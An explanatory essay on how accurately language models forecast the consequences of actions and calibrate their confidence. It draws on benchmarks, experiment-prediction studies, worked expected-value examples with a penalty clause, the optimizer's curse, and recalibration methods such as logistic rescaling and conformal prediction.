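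Models also changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits as for real ones. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that models over-react to being told of an edit. Part of the change could be noise, because a model often gives slightly different answers to the same question, so two forecasts can differ even when the edit does nothing. Asking the no-edit question twice would show how much of the reaction to placebos is noise.

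GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it was given tools and a manual with the game's rules and patterns from 447 other games. Its capture rose from −0.60 to +0.13, its accuracy on direction rose from 63% to 76%, and it reacted much less to placebos. So the failures come at least partly from missing information about how this version of FreeCiv works.

### From simulated worlds to real actions

Li, Yu and colleagues caution that they didn't test whether their results hold in other simulators or in human societies. Models with higher overall scores on their benchmark also tend to score higher on real forecasting leaderboards, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.95, but each correlation is based on only four to six models. For Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the correlations are 0.90 and 0.86 with two leaderboards and 0.37 with a third. These correlations can't show that the intervention tests in particular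 are valid, because the leaderboard questions are mostly about events that nobody intervenes in, and a more capable model tends to do better on everything.

Simulated worlds show that a model can get the direction of an effect right and still forecast worse than if it had ignored the action. They are poor evidence of how large that error would be for a real price cut. It could be larger, because real markets have more hidden causes than a game, or smaller, because models have read about many price cuts and probably very few edits to saved FreeCiv games. Alexander is more hopeful. He grants that the real world is harder to forecast, but sees no obvious reason why the extra difficulty of causal questions should differ between simulations and the real world.

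### Real experiments

Randomised experiments on people offer a direct check on a model's predictions, because chance decides who gets the treatment, so no common cause can distort the comparison. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The difference between the simulated groups was the predicted effect. Across 469 effects, the predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85.

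GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, since a model that tripled every effect would still have a correlation of 1. A company could use such a model to choose the most persuasive of five messages, but not to decide whether the message was worth the cost of sending.

Newer models overstate effects much less. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised, and asked them to predict effects that became public only after their training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. To compare outcomes as different as income and school attendance, Vivalt expressed effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies between people.

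GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 SD on 862 questions from 21 papers, compared with 0.082 SD for predicting the average effect from the other papers. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract the sampling noise in the published results, Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145, about 62% lower than the 0.0383 for always predicting zero effect. In CivWorldBench, however, every model did worse than always predicting zero effect.

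For Astra and two Claude models, an effect forecast to be 0.10 SD larger than another was on average 0.086 to 0.090 SD larger, so the forecasts exaggerated differences only slightly. Uncertainty estimates were also realistic for five of the six models, whose 80% intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. That is far better than the 51% that Ning and colleagues found for DeepSeek V4 Pro on machine-learning experiments.

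Typical users may get less accurate forecasts than these. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and models tended to forecast better when the plan was longer. Someone who asks "Should we cut the price?" provides far less detail. Some results could also have been in the training data, although the models still beat the average-effect benchmark after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones the models had forecast best.

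Models did much worse on two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) asked models for each participant's probability of getting vaccinated. In the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing. Four open models that the researchers had fine-tuned on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o estimated 4.2 points, but its training data may have included the published result.

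Fine-tuning the open models on pilot data from a fifth of the trial's participants made their predicted vaccination rates accurate. They then predicted that the payment would raise vaccination by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, close to the 1.6 points measured in the pilot. But across all five Swedish treatments, these models predicted the effects no more accurately than a forecast of no effect.

Batistoni and colleagues point out that a 5-point effect changes the Brier score by only about 0.002. A model that ignores the treatment can therefore still score well at forecasting who gets vaccinated. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

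The way the questions were asked may explain some of the difference between these results. Vivalt asked for the effect directly, whereas Batistoni and colleagues calculated it from separate predictions for treated and untreated people, much as CivWorldBench subtracts one forecast from another. If two forecasts have independent errors of typically 10 points each, the difference between them is typically off by 14 points, enough to hide an effect of 5. Asking for the effect directly avoids this, though Vivalt's newer models and fuller descriptions probably also helped. Asking the same model both kinds of question about the same experiment would show how much the wording matters.

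## What do these errors do to a decision based on expected value?

A person or program using a model's estimates to decide what to do usually takes the action with the highest expected value. Under this rule, a large error in a probability can leave the choice unchanged, while a small one can reverse it. Picking the highest of several estimates also introduces another error. If the model would carry out the action itself, the decision also depends on its estimate of its own success, which has been too high in tests so far.

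### The $5 million clause again

If p is the estimated probability that the penalty clause takes effect, the expected value of signing the contract, in dollars, is

10,000 × (1 − p) − 5,000,000 × p = 10,000 − 5,010,000 × p.

| Estimated probability | Expected value of signing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$10,000 | Sign |
| 0.1% | +$4,990 | Sign |
| 0.5% (the truth) | −$15,050 | Refuse |
| 5% | −$240,500 | Refuse |

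Signing has a positive expected value only if the risk is below 1 in 501, or just under 0.2%. Leaving the clause out of the estimate changes the expected value by $25,050 and leads the firm to sign. Putting the risk at 5% changes it by much more, $225,450, but the firm still doesn't sign.

Models are prone to both errors. They may ignore the clause when estimating a range of likely profits, but overestimate its probability when a question mentions it.

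Exaggerating the risk does no harm here because the contract is a bad one anyway, but it loses the firm money if it leads the firm to reject good contracts with the same clause. Suppose a firm can sign any of 1,000 such contracts. The clause has a 1-in-200 chance of taking effect in half of them and a 1-in-1,000 chance in the rest. Each of the safer contracts has an expected value of $4,990.

| Probability used | Contracts signed | Expected profit |
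|---|---|---|
| The correct one for each contract | The 500 safer ones | $2.5 million |
| 0 for every contract | All 1,000 | −$5.0 million |
| 5% for every contract | None | $0 |

Ignoring the clause costs the firm $7.5 million compared with using the correct probabilities, and exaggerating it costs $2.5 million. If 900 of the contracts were the safer kind, ignoring the clause would cost only $1.5 million and exaggerating it would cost $4.5 million. The mix of contracts therefore determines which error is worse. Exaggerating the risk can also lead the firm to overpay for insurance. If it believed the 5% figure, it would pay up to $250,000 to insure against the clause, although the insurer would expect to pay out only $25,000.

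### When the size of the loss varies

Because the penalty is always $5 million, the firm needs only its probability to work out the expected loss. But many losses have no fixed size. A data breach might cost $5 million or $500 million. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) argues that in such cases a good record on yes-or-no questions is a poor guide to how well a forecaster would do with real money at stake. He gives the example of a trader who tells his manager that the market will probably go up, while holding a position that pays if it goes down. His position is consistent with his forecast because a fall, though less likely than a rise, would be much larger. The contract is similar, since signing it makes money 199 times in 200 but the rare loss is much larger than the usual gain.

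To put this formally, let X be the loss, f(x) its probability density and K a threshold. The expected loss from cases above the threshold is

∫ x f(x) dx, taken from K to infinity,

and a common shortcut replaces it with K × P(X > K), as if every loss above K were exactly K. For a bell curve the shortcut works well far from the centre. At the level that 1 outcome in 1,000 exceeds, the true figure is only about 1.1 times the shortcut. Heavy-tailed losses behave differently. If the probability of exceeding K shrinks in proportion to K^(−α), the ratio is α / (α − 1) however far out the threshold lies. At α = 1.1, one of Taleb's examples, it is 11.

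Suppose the clause made the firm pay damages of at least $5 million, with α = 1.1. The average payment would be $55 million, and signing would be worth −$265,050. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.5% has the best possible expected Brier score, but multiplying that probability by $5 million gives $25,000, one-eleventh of the expected loss of $275,000. A forecaster who gives 2% overstates the probability fourfold, but the same calculation gives $100,000, which still understates the expected loss. A test showing that models give rare events too much probability therefore doesn't establish that they overestimate the harm. Taleb makes the same criticism of psychology experiments in which people appear to exaggerate rare dangers.

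Probability and expected payoff can even move in opposite directions. Taleb shows this with the lognormal distribution, a skewed curve often used for prices. If its mean stays fixed while its spread parameter rises from 0.5 to 2, the chance of a result above the mean falls from 40% to 16%, but the share of the expected value that comes from such results rises from 60% to 84%. Risky start-ups likewise succeed less often, but their successes are larger. Taleb also describes how Morgan Stanley tried in 2007 to protect itself against a "collapse" in real estate. Its position would profit from a mild decline but lose heavily in a severe one, so it could lose money even if it correctly predicted that prices would fall.

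Taleb and two co-authors later called research on superforecasters a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that forecasting tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks, and that organizers deliberately chose questions with chances between 10% and 90%. They also argued that precaution requires probabilities, because someone who wants drastic measures against one imaginable disaster but not another must be judging which is likelier. As an example of a useful forecast, they asked what a US president would have done differently in 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. They conceded that the methods that improve ordinary forecasts may help less as events get rarer.

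Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered by splitting the expected loss above K into two terms:

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral again from K to infinity.

A forecaster who is good at estimating P(X > K) gets only the first term right, and with heavy tails the second term can be much larger. According to the same paper, the tail exponent α is below 1 for pandemics and wars, so the mean is infinite and a decision rule based on expected value no longer works.

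A partial remedy is possible because the second term of the same formula consists entirely of yes-or-no probabilities. A user can ask for the chance that the loss exceeds $10 million, $20 million, $40 million and so on, and add up the results, but it is hard to know where to stop. With α = 1.1, half of the expected loss comes from payments more than 1,000 times the threshold, which here means above $5 billion, and nobody can check a model's probabilities for those. A firm can't lose more than it owns, however. If this one has $100 million, its average loss when the clause takes effect is about $18 million instead of $55 million, and the questions can stop at $100 million. The problem is much harder to solve for harms to a whole society, which have no cap at a level anyone would find acceptable.

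### Picking the best of ten estimates

An agent usually compares several actions and takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose that ten actions are all worth the same, and that each estimate has an independent error drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No estimate is biased, but the highest one is always the one with the largest error. The probability that all ten errors are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. The average of the largest error is therefore

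∫ x × 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54,

where φ is the bell curve itself and the integral covers all values of x. If the estimates are typically off by $100,000, the winner will look $154,000 better than it is. With three actions the figure is 0.85 standard deviations, and with thirty it is 2.04.

The name "optimizer's curse" comes from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The curse is weaker when some actions are better than others, because estimation errors then have less influence on which action is chosen. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper gives figures for three actions with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation of error apart, the agent picks the best action 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. When they are two apart, it picks the best action 92% of the time and the average disappointment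 is 0.21.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the agent hasn't necessarily made a bad choice. If all ten actions are equally good, picking any of them is fine. The harm comes from using the inflated estimate for something else, such as setting a budget or deciding whether to act at all. The inflated estimate also misleads anyone who judges a decision method by the benefits it predicts for its own choices. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two relied on evaluations of this kind. To show the problem, they simulated a refugee placement scheme in which no policy could beat random placement on expected employment, so any benefit a model reported would be spurious.

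The curse can be much worse when the model overlooks a possible disaster. Suppose an agent compares ten contracts that all contain the 1-in-200 clause, and the model misses the clause in 10% of the contracts it reads. A contract's estimated value is $10,000 if the model misses the clause and −$15,050 if it doesn't. There is a 65% chance that the model misses the clause in at least one of the ten contracts, and the agent will then sign a contract that loses $15,050 on average.

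### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what one would expect of such actions before seeing the estimate. Suppose that the true values of similar actions have mean m and variance τ², and that each estimate V is the true value μ plus an independent error ε with mean 0 and variance σ². One can then move every estimate part of the way towards m:

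adjusted value = m + k(V − m).

The adjusted value differs from the true value by (k − 1)(μ − m) + kε, so its mean squared error is

(1 − k)²τ² + k²σ².

This is smallest when

k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If both distributions are bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the same answer. When the ten actions are all equally good, τ² is zero, so k is zero and every adjusted value equals m, which removes the 1.54σ overestimate. When true values vary as much as the errors do, k is one half. The highest of ten raw estimates is then 2.18σ above m on average, but that action's true value is only 1.09σ above m on average, which matches its adjusted value.

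If all the errors have the same variance, shrinking lowers the winner's estimate but doesn't change which action wins. Shrinking can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who picks the highest label takes the box marked 60, which holds five fewer coins than the box marked 50.

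We can make the right choice by shrinking the noisy labels, even without knowing the true values of those boxes. The nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so k is 5 / 71.5, or 0.07. The label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the 50 in the box with the accurate label.

To shrink the estimates by the right amount, the user has to know how noisy they are. Models' own ranges are usually too narrow, so someone who takes them at face value will shrink too little. If true values vary as much as the errors, and a model states half the real standard deviation of its errors, the user will calculate k as 0.8 instead of 0.5. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that the results can also be sensitive to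 the prior, and propose giving each online experiment its own degree of shrinkage to reduce the problem. The formula doesn't help with the overlooked clause either, because that error is a rare, large mistake and doesn't follow a bell curve.

### Errors that all the estimates share

The figure of 1.54 assumes independent errors. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, one can split every error into a part that all ten estimates share and a part that is separate for each. The shared part cancels out when the agent compares the actions, so the average disappointment is

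1.54 × σ √(1 − ρ),

which is 1.09σ at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.49σ at 0.9. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses the same formula for selection in general.

A language model that rates ten versions of one plan probably makes highly correlated errors, because the same gaps in its knowledge affect all ten. This correlation weakens the curse but doesn't remove the shared error. If the model is too optimistic about every version, the agent may still rank them correctly and then carry out a plan that is worse than doing nothing. Asking the same model to check the winning plan won't reveal the error if the model repeats it. *Decision System Engineering* points out that when a model is optimistic about only some kinds of action, picking the highest estimate favours those kinds.

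### Contracts to write code

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested decisions in which the uncertain event was the model's own success. Each model played a software contractor. It saw a Python programming task, stated its chance of solving it in one attempt, and accepted or declined a contract that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. Each conversation contained nine contracts in a row, so the model could look back at its earlier failures. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences.

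For most models, they drew the tasks from 271 that every tested model had solved and 193 that every one had failed, and gave each contract an even chance of coming from either group. Accepting everything and declining everything both earn nothing on average, while a model that knew its abilities perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract. In general, the expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

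½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

All the models were overconfident and remained so after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Several other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it had become choosier, not because it had become better at telling which tasks it could solve. Suppose a model accepts every task at first and later accepts only the half it is most confident about, which contains 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones. Its profit rises from zero to 15 cents per contract, even though it is no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. The prompt also gave the models a strong hint to be choosier, since it said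 that a failed contract meant they had been overconfident and should be more judicious.

Barkan and colleagues then checked whether each model's choices fitted its own estimates. For each amount of money earned so far, they looked for a threshold in the estimated chance of success above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds accounted for most decisions. The models were risk-averse, requiring more than a 50% chance of success. A model that requires 70%, for example, treats losing a dollar as 2.3 times as bad as gaining one is good. This caution can offset overconfidence. A model that overstates every chance by 20 percentage points and requires 70% makes the same choices as a calibrated one that requires 50%.

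The researchers conclude that the models decided roughly rationally, given estimates that were too high. The thresholds are reasonable evidence for this. The researchers also checked that the value a model implicitly places on money always rises with the amount, but this adds little, because any threshold between 0 and 100% implies a rising value. Each model also wrote its probability immediately before its decision, which may have made the two more consistent. Since the stakes were always $1, the experiment couldn't show whether a model would require a higher chance of success if failure cost $10.

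### Confidence before and during long tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models judge their chances of success better once they have started work. They used 499 software repairs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. A model could run up to 70 commands per repair and estimated its chance of eventual success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering were no better at judging their chances than the others.

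The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved and more slowly on tasks they eventually failed. Their confidence therefore distinguished the two groups better at first, but later did so less well than at the start. An agent built to ask for help when its confidence drops would be least likely to ask after a long stretch of unsuccessful work.

Newer models are overconfident too. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) asked three open models to estimate, before starting, their chance of completing tasks such as configuring a server by typing commands. Overconfidence here is the average estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

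| Model | Success, TBLite | Overconfidence | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 | 62% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 | 32% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 | 22% | 41 |

With the $1 contracts, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates imply an average gain of about 25 cents per task on Terminal-Bench, but accepting the contracts would lose 57 cents per task. GLM-5.2's estimates imply a gain of 55 cents, and accepting would earn 25 cents, so it would still be profitable on average despite the model's overconfidence. But if failure cost $2.50, GLM-5.2's estimates would imply a gain of about 20 cents per task, while accepting would lose about 32 cents.

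The models were also poor at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Their Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and between 0.30 and 0.40 for the two small models. Predicting each model's average success rate for every task would score no worse than 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and 0.25 for the others. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success and then failed all 32 attempts.

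### Do models change their choices when the stakes change?

A model that decides by expected value should require more confidence when mistakes cost more. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and declining earns 0, a model with confidence c should answer when

c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, that is, when c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. In the contract, the possible loss is 500 times the gain, so the firm should sign only if it is 99.8% sure that the clause won't take effect, which matches the 1-in-501 threshold from the opening calculation.

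In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with prompts that stated a penalty of up to 100 for a wrong answer. The models almost never declined to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5-mini gave an average confidence of 67% at penalties of 10 and above, when it needed at least 91% to justify answering. Its choices matched the expected-value rule only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

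Wang and colleagues then had a program apply the rule to each model's stated confidence. This removed errors in applying the rule but not the models' overconfidence. All ten models scored better, and GPT-5-mini's score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten still scored below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* found a similar weakness in three models from 2024, and some evidence of its cause. The models answered too often when penalties were high and declined too often when they were low. In a sample of 100 responses to science questions, only 4 calculated an expected value. One response put its confidence at 95%, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 8 for a wrong one. It declined on the grounds that the loss outweighed the gain, although the expected value of answering was 0.95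 − 0.40 = +0.55. When the question was only a gamble on which of four boxes held a prize, 95 of 100 responses used expected values, and the choices were much better. The models could do the calculation but rarely did it while also working on a science question.

Whether a model answers or declines can depend more on the prompt's wording than on the stakes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their probability of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer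 was correct. Larger models may do better. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that always declined.

Other evidence supports Barkan and colleagues. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round was by far the best predictor of abstention in the second. They also altered the internal activity associated with confidence in one model, Gemma 3 27B. Raising confidence made the model abstain less and lowering it made the model abstain more, so confidence was a cause of the choice. The models also followed instructions about how confident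 they should be before answering, but imperfectly. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only if its confidence was below 10%. It should never have abstained, because the most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 25%.

Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes fixed and found that models accept tasks when their confidence is high enough. Wang and colleagues varied the stakes and found that the level of confidence models treated as high enough hardly changed. Both findings can hold for the same model if its confidence affects its choice but it doesn't work out how much confidence the stakes require. In that case, a good record at $1 stakes is weak evidence of what an agent will do when a mistake costs $5 million.

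It is therefore safer to ask the model for the probability and let a program do the comparison, as DeLLMa does, but the result still depends on good probabilities. Moon tried this after using the results from one set of trivia questions to adjust the models' confidence. With the same adjustment on a different set, at a threshold of 75%, the program scored worse than simply telling the models they could abstain.

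## How far can observed outcomes correct the estimates?

A record of a model's past estimates and their outcomes can help correct its later estimates. Users can rescale the model's probabilities, widen its ranges or combine its estimate with results from trials of the same action, and developers can train the model on the outcomes. These corrections work fairly well for ordinary risks when the new cases resemble the old ones. For rare disasters, the record is usually too short to correct the estimate reliably, and some corrections make it worse.

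### Rescaling probabilities

The simplest correction, logistic recalibration, replaces each stated probability p with

p′ = σ(a + b × logit p).

Here logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. The user finds the a and b that would have given the model's past forecasts the best average logarithmic score, then applies the same values to every new forecast. When a = 0, setting b below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, which helps an overconfident model, and setting b above 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. Changing a raises or lowers all the forecasts.

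In two quarters of Metaculus's tournaments, this correction improved forecasting bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by a modest 0.016 on average. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, using a variant based on p itself instead of its log-odds. The Brier score fell from 0.146 to 0.129 and the calibration error from 10.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Discrimination stayed the same because the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports small gains for Kimi K2.5 but no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

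The best b can also be above 1, because averaging several forecasts tends to pull them towards the middle. One system that combined ten forecasts per question improved its Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108 with b set to 1.73. The table shows the effect of two values of b when a is zero.

| Stated probability | After b = 0.7 | After b = 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89% | 99.4% |
| 70% | 64% | 81% |
| 2% | 6% | 0.12% |
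| 0.5% | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.0006% |

The changes are moderate in the middle of the range and drastic in the tail. In the contract example, signing is profitable on average if the chance of the $5 million penalty is below 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. If b is 0.7, a correct estimate of 0.1% becomes 0.8%, and the firm turns down a contract worth $4,990 on average. If b is 1.73, a correct estimate of 0.5% becomes about 0.01%, and the firm signs a contract that loses $15,050 on average.

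This can happen even when the overall score is good. Forecasts in the middle of the range largely determine b, and the formula assumes that the same b holds in the tail. That assumption is doubtful for language models, which often give too much probability to a rare event that the question names. When they do, raising 2% to 6% adds to the error.

Some systems also limit how extreme their forecasts can be. Murphy's system raises any forecast below 2% to 2%. This reduces the loss from a confident mistake, but the firm should sign only if the probability is below 2%, so the system can never produce a forecast that supports signing.

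### A correction that depends on the question

Logistic recalibration applies the same correction to every forecast of 10%, whereas Dai and colleagues' method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, can correct them differently depending on the question. A small language model takes the question and the original forecast as input and outputs a distribution over the event's probability, built from five Beta distributions (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread is meant to show how uncertain that probability is.

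Outcomes alone can't train the calibrator to produce the right spread. Two Beta distributions with a mean of 60% get the same score from a yes-or-no outcome, even if one is much wider. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus and the movement of prices on Polymarket.

The study used 7,824 questions for training and 1,614 later ones for testing. For Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrator reached a Brier score of 0.125 and a calibration error of 2.7 points, slightly better than logistic recalibration. It also improved discrimination a little. In a random pair of one event that happened and one that didn't, the event that happened had the higher forecast 74% of the time, up from 72%.

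Much of the improvement probably came from learning which kinds of question tend to resolve yes. A version of the calibrator that saw only the question, with no forecast from any model, scored 0.140, better than Claude's uncorrected 0.146. The human crowd scored 0.061.

Forecasts with a wider spread also had larger errors, which Dai and colleagues take as evidence that the spread is informative. But part of this relationship is automatic, because for a given amount of evidence, a Beta distribution is widest when its mean is near 50%, where even a perfect forecaster has the worst expected Brier score.

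### Widening the ranges

Conformal prediction corrects ranges without any assumption about why they are wrong. Epstein and colleagues used the following version on the estimation questions in FermiEval:

1. Take n past cases in which the model gave a range from L to U and the true figure y is available.
2. For each case, compute the miss, which is the larger of L − y and y − U. It is negative if y was inside the range.
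3. Sort the misses from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the coverage wanted.
4. Extend both ends of every new range by that amount.

Suppose a firm has 19 past repair bills and wants 90% ranges. It ranks the 19 misses from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.9 × 20 = 18. If that miss is $4,000, the firm widens each new range by $4,000 at both ends, so $20,000 to $30,000 becomes $16,000 to $34,000. When the new bill is like the old ones, its miss is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20 misses, so the chance that it is no larger than the 18th old miss is at least 18 in 20, or 90%.

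On FermiEval, this correction raised the share of answers that fell within the models' 99% ranges from about 65% to close to 99%. The Winkler score, which penalises wide ranges and missed answers, fell by 54% for GPT-4o-mini and by an average of 59% across the three main models. For 90% ranges, the average improvement was 25%.

GPT-4o-mini's score at the 99% level was still 109 after the correction. The score adds 1 for each power of ten in a range's width and 200 for each power of ten by which the range misses the true value. If 1% of the ranges still missed, then either the ranges were dozens of powers of ten wide on average or the misses were off by dozens of powers of ten. Such ranges can be nearly useless even if the right share of them contain the true value.

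Coverage is also guaranteed only on average. If small and large bills are equally common, ranges that contain every small bill and 80% of the large ones have 90% coverage overall, but a firm that cares about large bills gets only 80% coverage on those. It could compute a separate correction for large bills if it had enough past cases of them.

A 99% range requires at least 99 past cases, because with fewer the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list. With exactly 99, the correction equals the largest miss so far. Suppose a firm has signed 99 contracts with the 1-in-200 penalty clause, and the model gave a range of $10,000 to $10,000 each time. There is a 61% chance that the clause never took effect. The correction is then zero, and the ranges still leave out the loss. If the clause did take effect, the correction is $5.01 million, and every later range runs from a loss of $5 million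 to a gain of $5.02 million. The guarantee holds, but the firm can't learn from either range how likely the loss is.

### Updating on trials

When the same action can be repeated, its own results are better evidence than a model's record on other questions. A standard method treats the model's estimate as if it were a number of earlier trials. If the model states a failure rate p, the user gives it the weight of w trials, and k of n real trials fail, the revised estimate is

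(w × p + k) / (w + n).

Suppose a model estimates a 2% failure rate and the user counts that estimate as one failure in 50 trials. After 6 failures in 200 real trials, the updated estimate is (1 + 6) / (50 + 200) = 2.8%, between the model's 2% and the observed 3%. This is Bayes' rule with a Beta distribution as the prior, which also gives a 95% range of about 1.1% to 5.2%.

With 200 trials the weight hardly matters. A weight of 5 gives 3.0%, and even a weight of 1,000 gives 2.2%. It matters much more when there are few trials and no failures. After 30 successes in a row, the 2% estimate falls to 1.3% with a weight of 50 and to 0.3% with a weight of 5. But if the true failure rate is 2%, 30 successes in a row would still happen 55% of the time, so the low weight would often make the risk look smaller than it is.

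The weight given to a model's estimate should depend on how accurate its estimates of similar rates have been. The model's confidence is a poor substitute because it is only weakly related to accuracy.

### Starting from historical data

Another approach sets the starting estimate and its spread from past data, and uses the language model only to interpret new evidence. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this when a reliable history exists, as it does for a market price. When it doesn't, the language model supplies the starting estimate from general knowledge.

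LEAP then shows the model each piece of evidence separately, without the other evidence or the current forecast. The model doesn't make a forecast itself. For a numerical question, it reports what figure the evidence suggests and how strong the evidence is, and a program combines everything by Bayes' rule. For example, if past prices suggest 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and a news report suggests 120 with the same standard deviation, the combined estimate is 110 with a standard deviation of 7.1. If several articles repeat one source, the program counts them once.

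Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a model that read the same evidence all at once.

| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Model reads all the evidence at once | 0.184 |
| The same, but with LEAP's starting estimate | 0.151 |
| LEAP without a starting estimate | 0.213 |
| LEAP | 0.088 |

The starting estimate alone explains about a third of the improvement. Interpreting the evidence piece by piece helped only when combined with a starting estimate; without one, LEAP was worse calibrated than the ordinary method. Some of the benchmark's questions test web research more than forecasting, so the gains on real forecasts could differ.

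LEAP is weak on tail risk. When its starting estimate comes from data, it discards any evidence that points to a figure more than four standard deviations away, assuming that the model has probably made an error such as confusing units. This rule would also discard a correct report of an unprecedented crash. Even without the rule, the bell curves LEAP uses for numerical questions give such an event very little probability.

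### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several forecasts for a question whose outcome is now known but was not in the evidence the model was given. A program scores the forecasts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, using the Brier score. The training set had 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 program-generated ones, and the model saw each question once, in date order. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 and its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.062. The improved figures are for an average of seven forecasts, so some of the gain may come from averaging. The Brier score was 0.202 for OpenAI's much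 larger o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

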